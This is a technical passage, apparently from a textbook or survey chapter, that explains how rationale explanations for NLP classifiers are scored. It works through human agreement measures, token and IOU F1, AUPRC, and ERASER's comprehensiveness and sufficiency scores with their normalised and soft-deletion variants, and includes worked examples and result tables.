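| e-SNLI | Does one sentence entail or contradict another, or neither? | 16 | Words | More or less | 0.74 |

The last column gives Cohen's κ, which measures how far annotators agree beyond chance:

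κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of tokens on which two annotators agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Suppose one annotator marks "acting is truly superb" in "The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb", and another marks only "is truly superb". They agree on nine of the ten tokens, so p_o is 0.9. If they had marked 40% and 30% of the tokens at random, they would be expected to agree on 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.54 of them, so p_e is 0.54. κ is therefore (0.9 − 0.54)/(1 − 0.54), or about 0.78.

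The κ values in the table are only roughly comparable. For BoolQ, Movies and e-SNLI, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own vote, which makes agreement look higher. The figure for FEVER comes from only 24 documents. Evidence Inference has no figure because one medical professional marked each article. Marking an article took 31 minutes on average and cost $13.

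### Token F1, IOU F1 and AUPRC

Token F1 combines precision and recall as before, with both counted in tokens:

token F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Intersection over union (IOU) compares phrases. It is the number of tokens that two phrases share, divided by the number of tokens in either. DeYoung and colleagues count a selected phrase as a match if its IOU with a human phrase is more than 0.5. If the human rationale is "acting is truly superb", four possible selections score as follows:

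| Selection | Precision | Recall | Token F1 | Best IOU | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| is truly superb | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 | Yes |
| but the acting | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 | No |
| thin / acting / truly superb | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | No |
| the whole review | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.40 | No |

IOU F1 is then computed from whole phrases. If a model selects three phrases and one of them matches one of two human phrases, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and IOU F1 is 0.4. The third selection in the table has a good token F1 but an IOU F1 of zero, because the model broke the phrase into pieces.

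Methods that only give importance scores need a different measure, because token F1 would depend on the cut-off. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) covers every possible cut-off. In the FRESH example, "superb" had the highest score (0.28), followed by "thin" (0.20) and then "acting" and "truly" (0.12 each). A cut-off that keeps only "superb" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.25. One that keeps all four words has a precision and recall of 0.75. To include the remaining marked word, "is", the cut-off has to fall to 0.03, where precision is 0.5. Weighting each precision by the recall gained there gives

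0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.75

Random scores would give an AUPRC of about 0.4, which is the share of tokens in the human rationale. This chance level differs between datasets. For clinical trials, where annotators marked between 1% and 5% of the text, an AUPRC of 0.4 would be excellent.

### Agreement and accuracy

DeYoung and colleagues tested two kinds of select-then-predict model: the joint model of Lei and colleagues, trained with and without human rationales, and the BERT-to-BERT pipeline, which always trains on human rationales. Each cell gives the label score (accuracy for CoS-E, macro F1 for the other datasets) followed by token F1, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

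| Dataset | Joint, no human rationales | Joint, human rationales | BERT-to-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.461 / 0.000 | 0.708 / 0.468 |
| BoolQ | 0.380 / 0.000 | 0.381 / 0.000 | 0.544 / 0.134 |
| Movies | 0.920 / 0.322 | 0.914 / 0.285 | 0.860 / 0.145 |
| FEVER | 0.718 / 0.000 | 0.719 / 0.234 | 0.877 / 0.812 |
| MultiRC | 0.648 / 0.000 | 0.655 / 0.456 | 0.633 / 0.412 |
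| CoS-E | 0.476 / 0.000 | 0.477 / 0.331 | 0.344 / 0.519 |
| e-SNLI | 0.903 / 0.379 | 0.917 / 0.692 | 0.733 / 0.701 |

Trained without human rationales, the joint model had a token F1 of zero on five of the seven datasets. DeYoung and colleagues attribute the zeros on MultiRC and CoS-E to failed REINFORCE training. On Evidence Inference, BoolQ and FEVER, the joint model used older word vectors instead of BERT, so it can't be fairly compared with the pipeline on those datasets.

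The joint model scored a macro F1 of 0.718 on FEVER's labels despite selecting none of the marked evidence. It probably relied on telltale phrases in the claims. Its score of 0.461 on Evidence Inference is close to the 0.47 that Lehman and colleagues' network reached from the question alone. So a reasonable label score doesn't show that a model found the evidence, at least when the input includes a question or claim.

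In other results too, closer agreement with human rationales did not always come with higher accuracy. On CoS-E, the pipeline agreed best with the human rationales and had the lowest accuracy. On e-SNLI, the pipeline and the joint model trained with human rationales agreed with people about equally well, but their label scores differed by 18 points. Training with human rationales raised the joint model's token F1 on FEVER, MultiRC, CoS-E and e-SNLI, but raised its label score by at most 1.4 points.

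The Movies results depend heavily on how much text each model selected. The pipeline picks one sentence, which averages about 21 tokens. Annotators whom DeYoung and colleagues asked to mark all the evidence marked about 19% of a review, or roughly 148 tokens. Even a sentence containing only marked tokens would have a recall of about 0.14 and a token F1 of 0.25. The pipeline's token F1 of 0.145 is therefore less bad than it looks beside its 0.812 on FEVER, where a sentence is the right unit.

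The joint model's token F1 of 0.322 on Movies is about what it would get by selecting the whole review, which would give a precision of 0.19 and a recall of 1. Its IOU F1 was only 0.012, so it may have done something close to that. Training on human rationales lowered its token F1 to 0.285 but raised its IOU F1 to 0.124, which suggests that it had started to select recognisable phrases. A token F1 is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the rationale and the score for selecting everything.

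### Whether people can use the rationales

Another way to measure plausibility is to give people a rationale and ask them for the label. Jain and colleagues did this with 100 test items each from Movies and MultiRC. Three people read each rationale, chose one of two labels, and rated the text's readability from 1 to 5. The accuracy figures use the majority's choice.

| Rationale | Movies: accuracy | Movies: readability | MultiRC: accuracy | MultiRC: readability |
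|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 99% | 3.8 | 87% | 4.2 |
| FRESH, one span | 92% | 3.9 | 69% | 3.7 |
| FRESH, scattered words | 87% | 3.6 | 65% | 2.5 |
| Joint model, one span | 88% | 4.2 | 57% | 3.6 |
| Joint model, scattered words | 84% | 2.9 | 66% | 2.2 |
| Random, one span | 84% | 3.8 | 65% | 3.5 |
| Random, scattered words | 65% | 2.1 | 58% | 2.4 |

People found spans easier to read than scattered words from the same source. The joint model's spans were the easiest to read on Movies, but people labelled fewer reviews correctly from them than from FRESH's spans.

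The important comparison is with random spans. FRESH's spans were 8 points better than random ones on Movies, but only 4 points better on MultiRC. With 100 items per dataset, the MultiRC difference could easily be chance, and the Movies difference is suggestive at best. Human rationales were far better than anything else on MultiRC, so the texts contained useful evidence that FRESH mostly did not select.

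The study has people make predictions from the rationale in place of the BERT predictor, so it tests whether the rationale is sufficient for people but doesn't test how the BERT predictor used it.

### Evidence that annotators leave out

All these overlap scores use the human rationale as the correct answer, but annotators often stop once they have marked enough text to support the label. In the Movies validation data, the original rationales covered 7.5% of the text. When DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive rationales for 50 of those reviews, the share rose to 19.1%. For clinical trials, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%.

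A model that selected exactly the exhaustive film-review evidence would have a precision of about 0.39 and a token F1 of about 0.56 against the original annotations, even though it had made no mistakes. Researchers don't always agree on which annotations are complete. DeYoung and colleagues treat FEVER's as more or less exhaustive, but Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, do not expect them to cover all the relevant text.

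Annotators also disagree about what counts as evidence. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, studied HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 English social media posts that three people each labelled as normal, offensive or hate speech. Agreement on the rationales was 0.49 by Krippendorff's α, a measure similar to κ. The average IOU between annotators was 0.35, so one annotator's rationale would often not count as a match for another's.

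Researchers usually combine annotators' marks by majority vote, which hides disagreement between them. For one post about immigration, two annotators chose the label "hate speech" and the third chose "offensive". Only the third marked "culture", "refugees" and "idiot", so the majority rationale omits all three words. A model that selected "idiot" would lose precision, even though one annotator considered it evidence. Muscato and colleagues argue for keeping a graded rationale, which records how many annotators marked each word.

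### When a human rationale is not enough for a model

Carton and colleagues tested human rationales the way researchers usually test a model's rationales. They trained classifiers on full texts from six datasets, four of them from ERASER, then measured how much the probability of the predicted label fell when a classifier received only the human rationale, and how much it fell when the classifier received only the rest of the text. A good rationale should cause a small fall in the first case and a large one in the second.

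Human rationales often failed one of these tests, sometimes because the annotator had left something out. One FEVER claim is that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997. The annotator marked the release date but not the album's title, which was in the previous sentence. With only the marked text as input, the model's probability for the predicted label fell by 0.995. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked one, and removing it changed the probability by only 0.001.

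In other cases the classifier was at fault. An e-SNLI annotator marked "sits" and "laying" to show that two descriptions of a man contradict each other. Those two words are enough for a person, but when the classifier was given only those words, the probability of the predicted label fell by 0.998. For a Wikipedia comment without an attack, the empty rationale appeared almost perfectly sufficient because the classifier predicted "no attack" even for an empty input.

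RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, was the most accurate of the four kinds of classifier that Carton and colleagues tested. But on five of the six datasets, human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest, two much simpler methods. This is probably because RoBERTa makes more use of the context around a phrase. The quality of a human rationale therefore depends on the model it is tested with.

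The size of the fall in probability is also a poor guide to accuracy. Removing irrelevant text can lower a classifier's confidence but raise its accuracy. RoBERTa's average fall was about 0.15 on both MultiRC and SST, but with rationales alone its accuracy rose on MultiRC and dropped on SST.

Part of the problem is that the classifier was trained on full texts rather than fragments. Carton and colleagues therefore also trained RoBERTa on human rationales alone. On four of the six datasets, this model was more accurate on rationales than the model trained on full texts, and on three of those it also beat the full-text model's accuracy on full texts. Overall, human rationales led to good accuracy on FEVER, MultiRC and Movies, mixed results on e-SNLI, and poor ones on SST and the Wikipedia comments.

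These gains may not come from the meaning of the marked words. The e-SNLI annotators were allowed to mark words only in the second sentence if the label was "neutral", but had to mark words in both sentences if it was "contradiction". A predictor trained on these rationales could therefore learn that an empty first sentence means "neutral". This is a form of encoding caused by the annotation rules rather than by a selector.

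Token F1 also counts every marked word equally, which matters more on some tasks than others. When Carton and colleagues removed random words from human rationales, sufficiency fell slowly for film reviews and Wikipedia comments, whose rationales repeat the same kind of evidence. It fell quickly for FEVER, MultiRC and e-SNLI, where the model has to compare two texts. A model may therefore miss a third of a film-review rationale without losing anything important, but the same omission from an e-SNLI rationale may remove the word that decides the answer.

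### Training on human rationales

If a model ignores the evidence that people mark, an obvious remedy is to train it on that evidence. The usual method adds a second term to the loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

The explanation loss is large when the model's importance scores, often its attention weights, differ from the human rationale. The classifier still takes the whole text as input, so this is not a select-then-predict model. The classifier doesn't require a human rationale at test time.

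The effect on accuracy is usually small and hard to predict. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* applied the method to four language models on 14 versions of six classification tasks. Average performance improved in six to eight of the 14, depending on the model. The clearest gain was for BERT in recognising arguments on topics absent from training, where F1 rose by 14% relative to ordinary training, compared with only 1% on familiar topics. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) used a somewhat different approach and reported gains of 3% on MultiRC, 1% on FEVER and 0.4% on e-SNLI.

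Marking rationales may also be a poor use of annotators' time if accuracy is the only goal. Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability*, trained clinical text classifiers to identify from pathology reports where a cancer started. They added 96,679 expert rationales to 87,252 training reports, treating each rationale as a short extra report. The better of their two models rose from 90.0% to 90.4% accuracy. Adding the same number of ordinary labelled reports instead raised it to 90.8%. The other model rose from 88.5% to 88.8% with the rationales and to 90.3% with the ordinary reports.

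Training on human rationales makes a model's importance scores match them much more closely. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained the weights of one attention head in BERT to match the majority rationales in HateXplain. IOU F1 rose from 0.130 with ordinary BERT attention to 0.539, and token F1 rose from 0.497 to 0.651. Macro F1 for the labels barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.682.

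It is much less clear that the model relied more on the highlighted words. Removing them lowered the probability of the predicted label by 0.417, compared with 0.447 for ordinary BERT. The highlighted words were slightly more sufficient, so the evidence is mixed, but neither change was nearly as large as the fourfold rise in IOU F1. When Eilertsen and colleagues increased the weight of the explanation loss from 0 to 100, IOU F1 for the trained head rose from 0.019 to 0.572, while label F1 stayed between 0.67 and 0.69. BERT has 144 attention heads, and the other 143 could still use any information that predicted the label.

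Muscato and colleagues repeated the experiment with different ways of combining the annotators' marks. On Portuguese Instagram comments, training on majority rationales gave an IOU F1 of 0.716 and a label F1 of 0.906. One version trained on graded labels and rationales had an IOU F1 of 0.105 and a label F1 of 0.896. The results come from only one random seed, but such a large difference in IOU F1 with so little change in label F1 suggests that the classifier didn't depend much on how closely its attention matched the annotators' rationales.

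Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested this more directly. They trained a model on film-review sentences so that the attention weights in its last layer would match human rationales. They then computed importance scores for the same model with methods not used in training. If the model had come to rely on the words humans had marked, those scores should also have moved towards the human rationales.

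The measure of agreement is AUC, the percentage chance that a token marked by annotators scores higher than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. Attention rollout combines attention weights from all the layers, and DecompX traces each token's contribution through the whole model. The figures are averages over 15 random seeds.

| Training | AUC, last-layer attention | AUC, rollout | AUC, DecompX | Label F1 |
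|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.6 | 27.9 | 58.5 | 93.0 |
| Last-layer attention matched | 78.6 | 27.9 | 58.4 | 93.6 |
| Last-layer attention matched, strict limit | 87.6 | 28.2 | 57.6 | 93.4 |
| Rollout matched, strict limit | 63.2 | 89.1 | 76.9 | 90.8 |

Matching the last layer's attention to human annotation more than doubled its agreement with people, but barely changed the agreement for rollout and DecompX. Agreement for another method, ALTI, rose modestly, from 59.0 to 64.5. Ferreira and colleagues looked at each layer and found that only the last layer's attention had moved closer to the human annotation. This can happen because earlier layers mix information across positions, so a large weight on the position of "superb" can still pass on information from "but" or "thin".

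The model also did better on some unfamiliar data, such as the Movies reviews, where label F1 rose from 91.0 to 93.1. Much of the gain came from fewer training runs doing badly. The other importance scores show little sign that the model relied more on the right words.

In the last two rows of the table, Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation loss to stay below a strict limit. The model could meet this limit without changing much else when the explanations came from last-layer attention, but not when they came from rollout, which depends on every layer. Training with rollout made the classifier rely more on the words that people mark, and agreement rose by all the measures. But label F1 fell by about two points, and on the Movies reviews it fell from 91.0 to 89.6.

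## Scoring faithfulness by deleting text

Agreement with human rationales measures plausibility. To measure faithfulness, DeYoung and colleagues delete part of the text and see how much the model's prediction changes. If a classifier relied on "acting is truly superb" to judge a film review positive, it should become less sure when those words are deleted and stay about as sure when everything else is deleted.

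### Two differences in probability

Let m(x)_j be the probability that a model m gives to label j when it reads the text x. The label j is whichever one the model predicts from the full text, and it stays fixed when the text changes. With r for the rationale and x∖r for the complement, ERASER's two scores are

comprehensiveness score = m(x)_j − m(x∖r)_j

sufficiency score = m(x)_j − m(r)_j

Suppose a classifier gives these probabilities for the film review:

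| Text | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| The plot is thin but the acting is truly superb | 0.90 |
| The plot is thin but the | 0.35 |
| acting is truly superb | 0.94 |

The comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, and the sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.94 = −0.04.

Both scores can range from −1 to 1. A high comprehensiveness score means the model's prediction depended on the deleted words. A score near zero means it didn't, either because the model didn't use those words or because the remaining text contains equally good evidence. A negative score means the model became more confident in its original prediction after the rationale was deleted.

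For sufficiency, lower is better. A high score means the model is much less confident with only the rationale than with the full text, and a score near zero means it is about equally confident with either. Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, take a negative score as support for the claim that the rationale is sufficient. That is reasonable, but a negative score also shows that the complement affected the prediction, as in the example, where "thin" counted against the label. ferret, a software library for evaluating explanations, lists 0 as the best sufficiency score, which seems a better target if the aim is faithfulness.

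Neither score uses the correct label, so a rationale for a wrong prediction can score very well. The scores also don't penalise length, and Carton and colleagues point out that a rationale consisting of the entire text does well on both. Comparisons therefore make sense only between rationales of similar length.

Some later papers reverse the direction of sufficiency. Carton and colleagues use

1 − max(0, m(x)_j − m(r)_j)

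so that higher is better and the result lies between 0 and 1. The example then scores a perfect 1, as would any rationale that led to a probability of 0.90 or more. *Comparing Explanation Faithfulness between Multilingual and Monolingual Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024) also treats higher as better, and divides each score by the score for random importance values, so anything above 1 is better than random. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) keeps the original direction but uses the logarithm of the probability. The example's comprehensiveness score would then be 0.94 instead of 0.55, and a fall from 0.9 to 0.09 would count the same as a fall from 0.1 to 0.01.

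The two scores can also disagree about which rationale is better. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with an input that has four features. Scaled so that the model's probability on the full input is 1, their example gives:

| Rationale | Probability on rationale | Probability on complement | Sufficiency score | Comprehensiveness score |
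|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Features 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

Features 2 and 3 are the better rationale by sufficiency, and features 3 and 4 by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the scores disagree because they test different claims about the model, not because of a measurement error. "Faithful" is too loose a requirement to settle which claim matters, so users have to justify their choice of score by the purpose of the explanation, such as telling a loan applicant why a bank refused them.

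### From importance scores to an average

A researcher who scores tokens with attention, gradients or LIME needs a cut-off before deleting anything. DeYoung and colleagues keep the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the average length of the human rationales in that dataset. With k = 4 and the importance scores from the FRESH example, the rationale for the film review would be "thin", "acting", "truly" and "superb".

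The cut-off varies a lot between datasets. In the training data, human rationales cover about 9% of a film review but 27% of an e-SNLI text. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) notes that this makes scores from different datasets incomparable.

DeYoung and colleagues therefore also average over several cut-offs, namely the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens. With r_k for the tokens up to cut-off k, and B for the number of cut-offs, the averaged comprehensiveness score is

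1/(B + 1) × Σ [m(x)_j − m(x∖r_k)_j], for k = 0 to B

This is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). The name refers to a graph of the model's probability against the amount of text deleted, where a faithful ranking should make the curve fall early and leave a large area above it. Suppose the probability drops as follows:

| Tokens deleted | 0% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
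| Drop in probability | 0 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

The drops add up to 1.57. The formula also counts the zero step, where nothing is deleted, so the average is 1.57/6 = 0.26. Counting this step lowers every comprehensiveness score by a sixth, which doesn't affect comparisons of methods on one model but does matter when comparing papers. The ferret library leaves the step out, which would give 1.57/5 = 0.31, and also skips any cut-off that selects the same tokens as the previous one. For sufficiency, the formula taken literally would compare the full text with an empty one at the zero step, and that difference is usually not zero.

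Researchers also choose different cut-offs. Tropeano and colleagues use 10% to 50% in steps of 10 percentage points. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* uses the top one to five tokens for short texts and the top 1% to 5% for long ones. It is therefore hard to interpret an averaged comprehensiveness of 0.3 without knowing how the researchers calculated it.

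### ERASER's results

DeYoung and colleagues trained one classifier for each dataset and computed importance scores for it from attention, gradients and LIME. They also tried random scores, averaged over ten runs. Each cell gives the averaged comprehensiveness score, then the averaged sufficiency score.

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | −0.002 / −0.023 | 0.046 / −0.138 | 0.006 / −0.128 | −0.001 / −0.026 |
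| BoolQ | 0.010 / 0.022 | 0.024 / 0.031 | 0.028 / −0.154 | 0.000 / 0.005 |
| Movies | 0.129 / 0.097 | 0.142 / 0.112 | 0.187 / 0.093 | 0.058 / 0.330 |
| FEVER | 0.037 / 0.122 | 0.059 / 0.136 | 0.212 / 0.014 | 0.034 / 0.122 |
| MultiRC | 0.036 / 0.052 | 0.077 / 0.064 | 0.213 / −0.079 | 0.029 / 0.081 |
| CoS-E | 0.080 / 0.217 | 0.124 / 0.226 | 0.223 / 0.143 | 0.072 / 0.224 |
| e-SNLI | 0.105 / 0.583 | 0.180 / 0.472 | 0.437 / 0.389 | 0.081 / 0.487 |

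LIME did best on both scores for every dataset except Evidence Inference, where gradients did. On e-SNLI, LIME's comprehensiveness score was 0.437, compared with 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. On FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, attention was within 0.01 of random. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also derives its scores from the model's output on texts with words removed.

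The other scores in the table have to be compared with the random column. On e-SNLI, LIME's sufficiency score of 0.389 is poor in absolute terms but better than the 0.487 from random scores and the 0.583 from attention. High values are expected there because the texts are so short that the top 1% or 5% is about one token at most. On Evidence Inference, random scores gave an apparently excellent −0.026, but the classifier's macro F1 was only 0.429 and its predictions barely changed whichever tokens were removed. DeYoung and colleagues observe that differences between scoring methods tend to be marginal when a model does poorly on its task. The results for Evidence Inference and BoolQ, where the classifier's F1 was 0.471, are therefore weak evidence about any of the methods.

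Agreement with people gives a different ranking. These are the AUPRC values for the same importance scores:

| Dataset | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.016 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Movies | 0.417 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.259 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.232 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.224 | 0.208 | 0.186 |
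| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.585 | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.416 | 0.513 | 0.357 |

Attention agreed best with the human rationales on five of the seven datasets, but on all five it scored lower on comprehensiveness than both gradients and LIME. On the other two, FEVER and e-SNLI, LIME agreed best with the human rationales and also had the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores.

The strength of the contrast varies by dataset. On BoolQ, attention was far better than LIME at finding the passages that people marked (0.525 against 0.073), but both comprehensiveness scores were close to zero. On CoS-E, random scores matched human annotations almost as well as attention did. MultiRC is a better example, because attention had a modest lead in agreement with human annotations (0.244 against 0.208), while LIME's comprehensiveness score was about six times as high. This is what one would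 expect if attention produces plausible but not very faithful rationales.

### Select-then-predict models

DeYoung and colleagues did not report these scores for select-then-predict models, which they considered faithful by design as long as the selector and predictor are independent. In any case, the sufficiency score would have told them nothing. When a select-then-predict model reads the full text, its output is the predictor's output on the rationale:

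m(x)_j = m_p(r)_j

If a researcher then gives the predictor the same rationale, the sufficiency score is

m_p(r)_j − m_p(r)_j = 0

This is true of any rationale, including a hyphen or a handful of random words.

A rationale that scores zero can also lack information needed for the task. *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) gives an example with a written explanation instead of an extract. A predictor reads "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time" and has to choose between "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion" without seeing the question. In the paper's experiments, predictors without the question were less accurate than those with it, especially on CoS-E. A select-then-predict model that dropped the question would have the same problem and still get a perfect sufficiency score. Comparing its accuracy with that of a full-text classifier, as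 Jain and colleagues did for FRESH, can reveal the loss.

The sufficiency score is guaranteed to be zero only if the rationale goes straight to the predictor. If the whole model is run on "acting is truly superb", the selector chooses again and may keep only "superb", which could change the probability. The comprehensiveness score isn't guaranteed to be zero either. Given only the remaining text, "The plot is thin but the", the predictor would probably assign "positive" a lower probability. But the predictor didn't receive those words for its original prediction, so the score measures how much evidence the selector left out, not what the predictor used.

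### Why scores from different models are not comparable

Both scores depend on the model as well as on the rationale. In Carton and colleagues' experiments, the same human rationales were usually less sufficient for RoBERTa than for simpler classifiers, but they were much more comprehensive for it. Even for a single RoBERTa model, the scores continued to fluctuate during training after accuracy had settled, which took one pass through the training data. Carton and colleagues warn that such fluctuations could decide a close comparison.

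Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, explain part of the problem with two toy models. Each has four input features, with a value of 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

When all four features are present, both models output 1, and the weights are exactly the right importance scores. Edin and colleagues delete the features one at a time, starting with the most important, and average the drops without a zero step:

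f₁: (0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0)/4 = 0.75

f₂: (0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0)/4 = 0.90

Both explanations are perfectly faithful, but f₂ scores higher on comprehensiveness because it relies on fewer features. It also has the better sufficiency score (0.35 against 0.50), which Edin and colleagues compute by deleting the least important features first.

The best possible comprehensiveness score also depends on how a model combines features. Suppose a model adds 0.7 if either of two features is present and 0.3 if either of two others is. Deleting only one feature of a pair changes nothing, and the best possible score is 0.6. If the model instead requires both features of each pair, deleting one removes the pair's whole contribution, and the best possible score is 0.925. A classifier that gives a positive label when a text contains either "superb" or "great" resembles the first case.

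Edin and colleagues then tested real classifiers on very short Yelp reviews, trying every order of deletion to find the highest and lowest possible scores. The upper limit was around 0.3 for a RoBERTa model trained on IMDB and around 0.8 for a BERT model trained on Yelp. A comprehensiveness score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the RoBERTa model and poor for the BERT model. Edin and colleagues found eleven papers in leading venues that had compared such scores across models, including the 2023 paper by Li and colleagues. (The accuracy figures for FRESH in that paper don't depend on these scores.)

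The same concern applies to a more recent result. Tropeano and colleagues removed up to 16 attention layers from each of five Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with four to eight billion parameters, then measured comprehensiveness and sufficiency for LIME and a related method, Kernel SHAP. The scores often got worse, and sometimes changed considerably while accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that removing layers can make explanations less faithful. They may be right, but each shortened model is a different model and they used the ordinary averages, so some of the change could have come from a shift in the best possible score, for example because a shortened model relied on more words.

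### Normalised scores

Carton and colleagues proposed a simple correction that compares each rationale with an empty text. Write S(r) for their reversed sufficiency score, S(∅) for the same score when the model receives no text, and C(r) for comprehensiveness with negative values set to zero. The normalised scores are

normalised sufficiency = (S(r) − S(∅)) / (1 − S(∅))

normalised comprehensiveness = C(r) / (1 − S(∅))

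If the film-review classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.30 on an empty text, then 1 − S(∅) is 0.60, and normalisation raises the comprehensiveness score from 0.55 to 0.92. Normalisation also gives every empty rationale a score of zero. It makes the biggest difference when a model has a default label, like the "no attack" that made an empty rationale look sufficient for a harmless Wikipedia comment.

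On FEVER, human rationales seemed more comprehensive for refuted claims than for supported ones, but normalisation removed most of the difference. A similar gap between labels remained on Movies and MultiRC, so a default label can't fully explain the gap there.

An empty text is only one reference point, and it does not account for how many words a model uses or how it combines them. Edin and colleagues instead use the highest and lowest scores that any order of deletion would give for the same model and text:

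normalised score = (score − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

With this correction, f₁ and f₂ both have a comprehensiveness score of 1 and a sufficiency score of 0, as two perfect explanations should.

Finding the limits takes a lot of computation, because even a text of 12 tokens has about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the B most promising partial orders at each step. This takes about B × N² runs of the model for N tokens, compared with N for the ordinary score. With B = 5, a text of 100 tokens took about a minute on an A100 graphics processor, and one of 512 tokens took about ten minutes. B = 5 was enough for most datasets, but AG-News required B = 1,000.

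Edin and colleagues compared rankings before and after normalisation for twelve models and eight methods of computing importance scores. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if the order stays the same and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
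| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalisation usually changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of methods. The exception was sufficiency on SNLI, where the ranking of models did not change. Edin and colleagues recommend normalising except when comparing methods on a single model. ERASER compares LIME with attention in this way, so normalising would probably not change its ranking.

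Large differences between models remained after normalisation. On Yelp, the best method, DecompX, scored 0.75 for comprehensiveness with a BERT model and 0.44 with a RoBERTa model, both trained on IMDB. Edin and colleagues suggest that most methods assume that words contribute independently, and that this assumption fits some models better than others. They have not tested this explanation.

### Soft deletion

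A cut-off also discards information about how important each token is. If two methods select "truly" and "superb", they get the same score even if one considers "superb" ten times as important and the other considers the two words equal. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, instead delete part of every token. Their method takes the list of numbers that represents each token and randomly sets some of them to zero:

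x′_i = x_i ⊙ e_i

Here x_i is the list of numbers for token i, and e_i is a list of random zeros and ones. Each entry of e_i is 1 with probability a_i, the token's importance score, in the sufficiency test and 1 − a_i in the comprehensiveness test. With a score of 0.28, "superb" keeps about 28% of its numbers in the sufficiency test and 72% in the comprehensiveness test. With a score of 0.02, "the" keeps about 2% and 98%. Zhao and Aletras then apply Carton and colleagues' normalisation.

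They hoped this would also reduce the problem of out-of-distribution inputs, since the model no longer receives a text with whole words missing. To test whether the soft scores were better, they used diagnosticity, which Chun Sik Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022. It is the share of cases in which a faithfulness score rates real importance scores above random ones. The table compares soft deletion with ordinary hard deletion, which averages over ERASER's five cut-offs.

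| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, hard | Comprehensiveness, soft | Sufficiency, hard | Sufficiency, soft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.384 | 0.467 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.315 | 0.628 | 0.344 | 0.560 |
| AG-News | 0.416 | 0.649 | 0.385 | 0.294 |
| MultiRC | 0.434 | 0.406 | 0.282 | 0.527 |
| Average | 0.394 | 0.529 | 0.349 | 0.462 |

Soft deletion did better on average, but the absolute values were low. Without ties, random guessing would give 0.5, and the hard-deletion scores were below that on every dataset. Ties count against a score, which may explain some of this. Diagnosticity also assumes that real importance scores are more faithful than random ones. If some of the methods were no better than random for these models, even a score that measured faithfulness perfectly would have low diagnosticity.

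For hard scores, diagnosticity generally fell as rationales got longer, even though the comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores improved. Choosing the rationale length with the best scores could therefore make the measurement less trustworthy.

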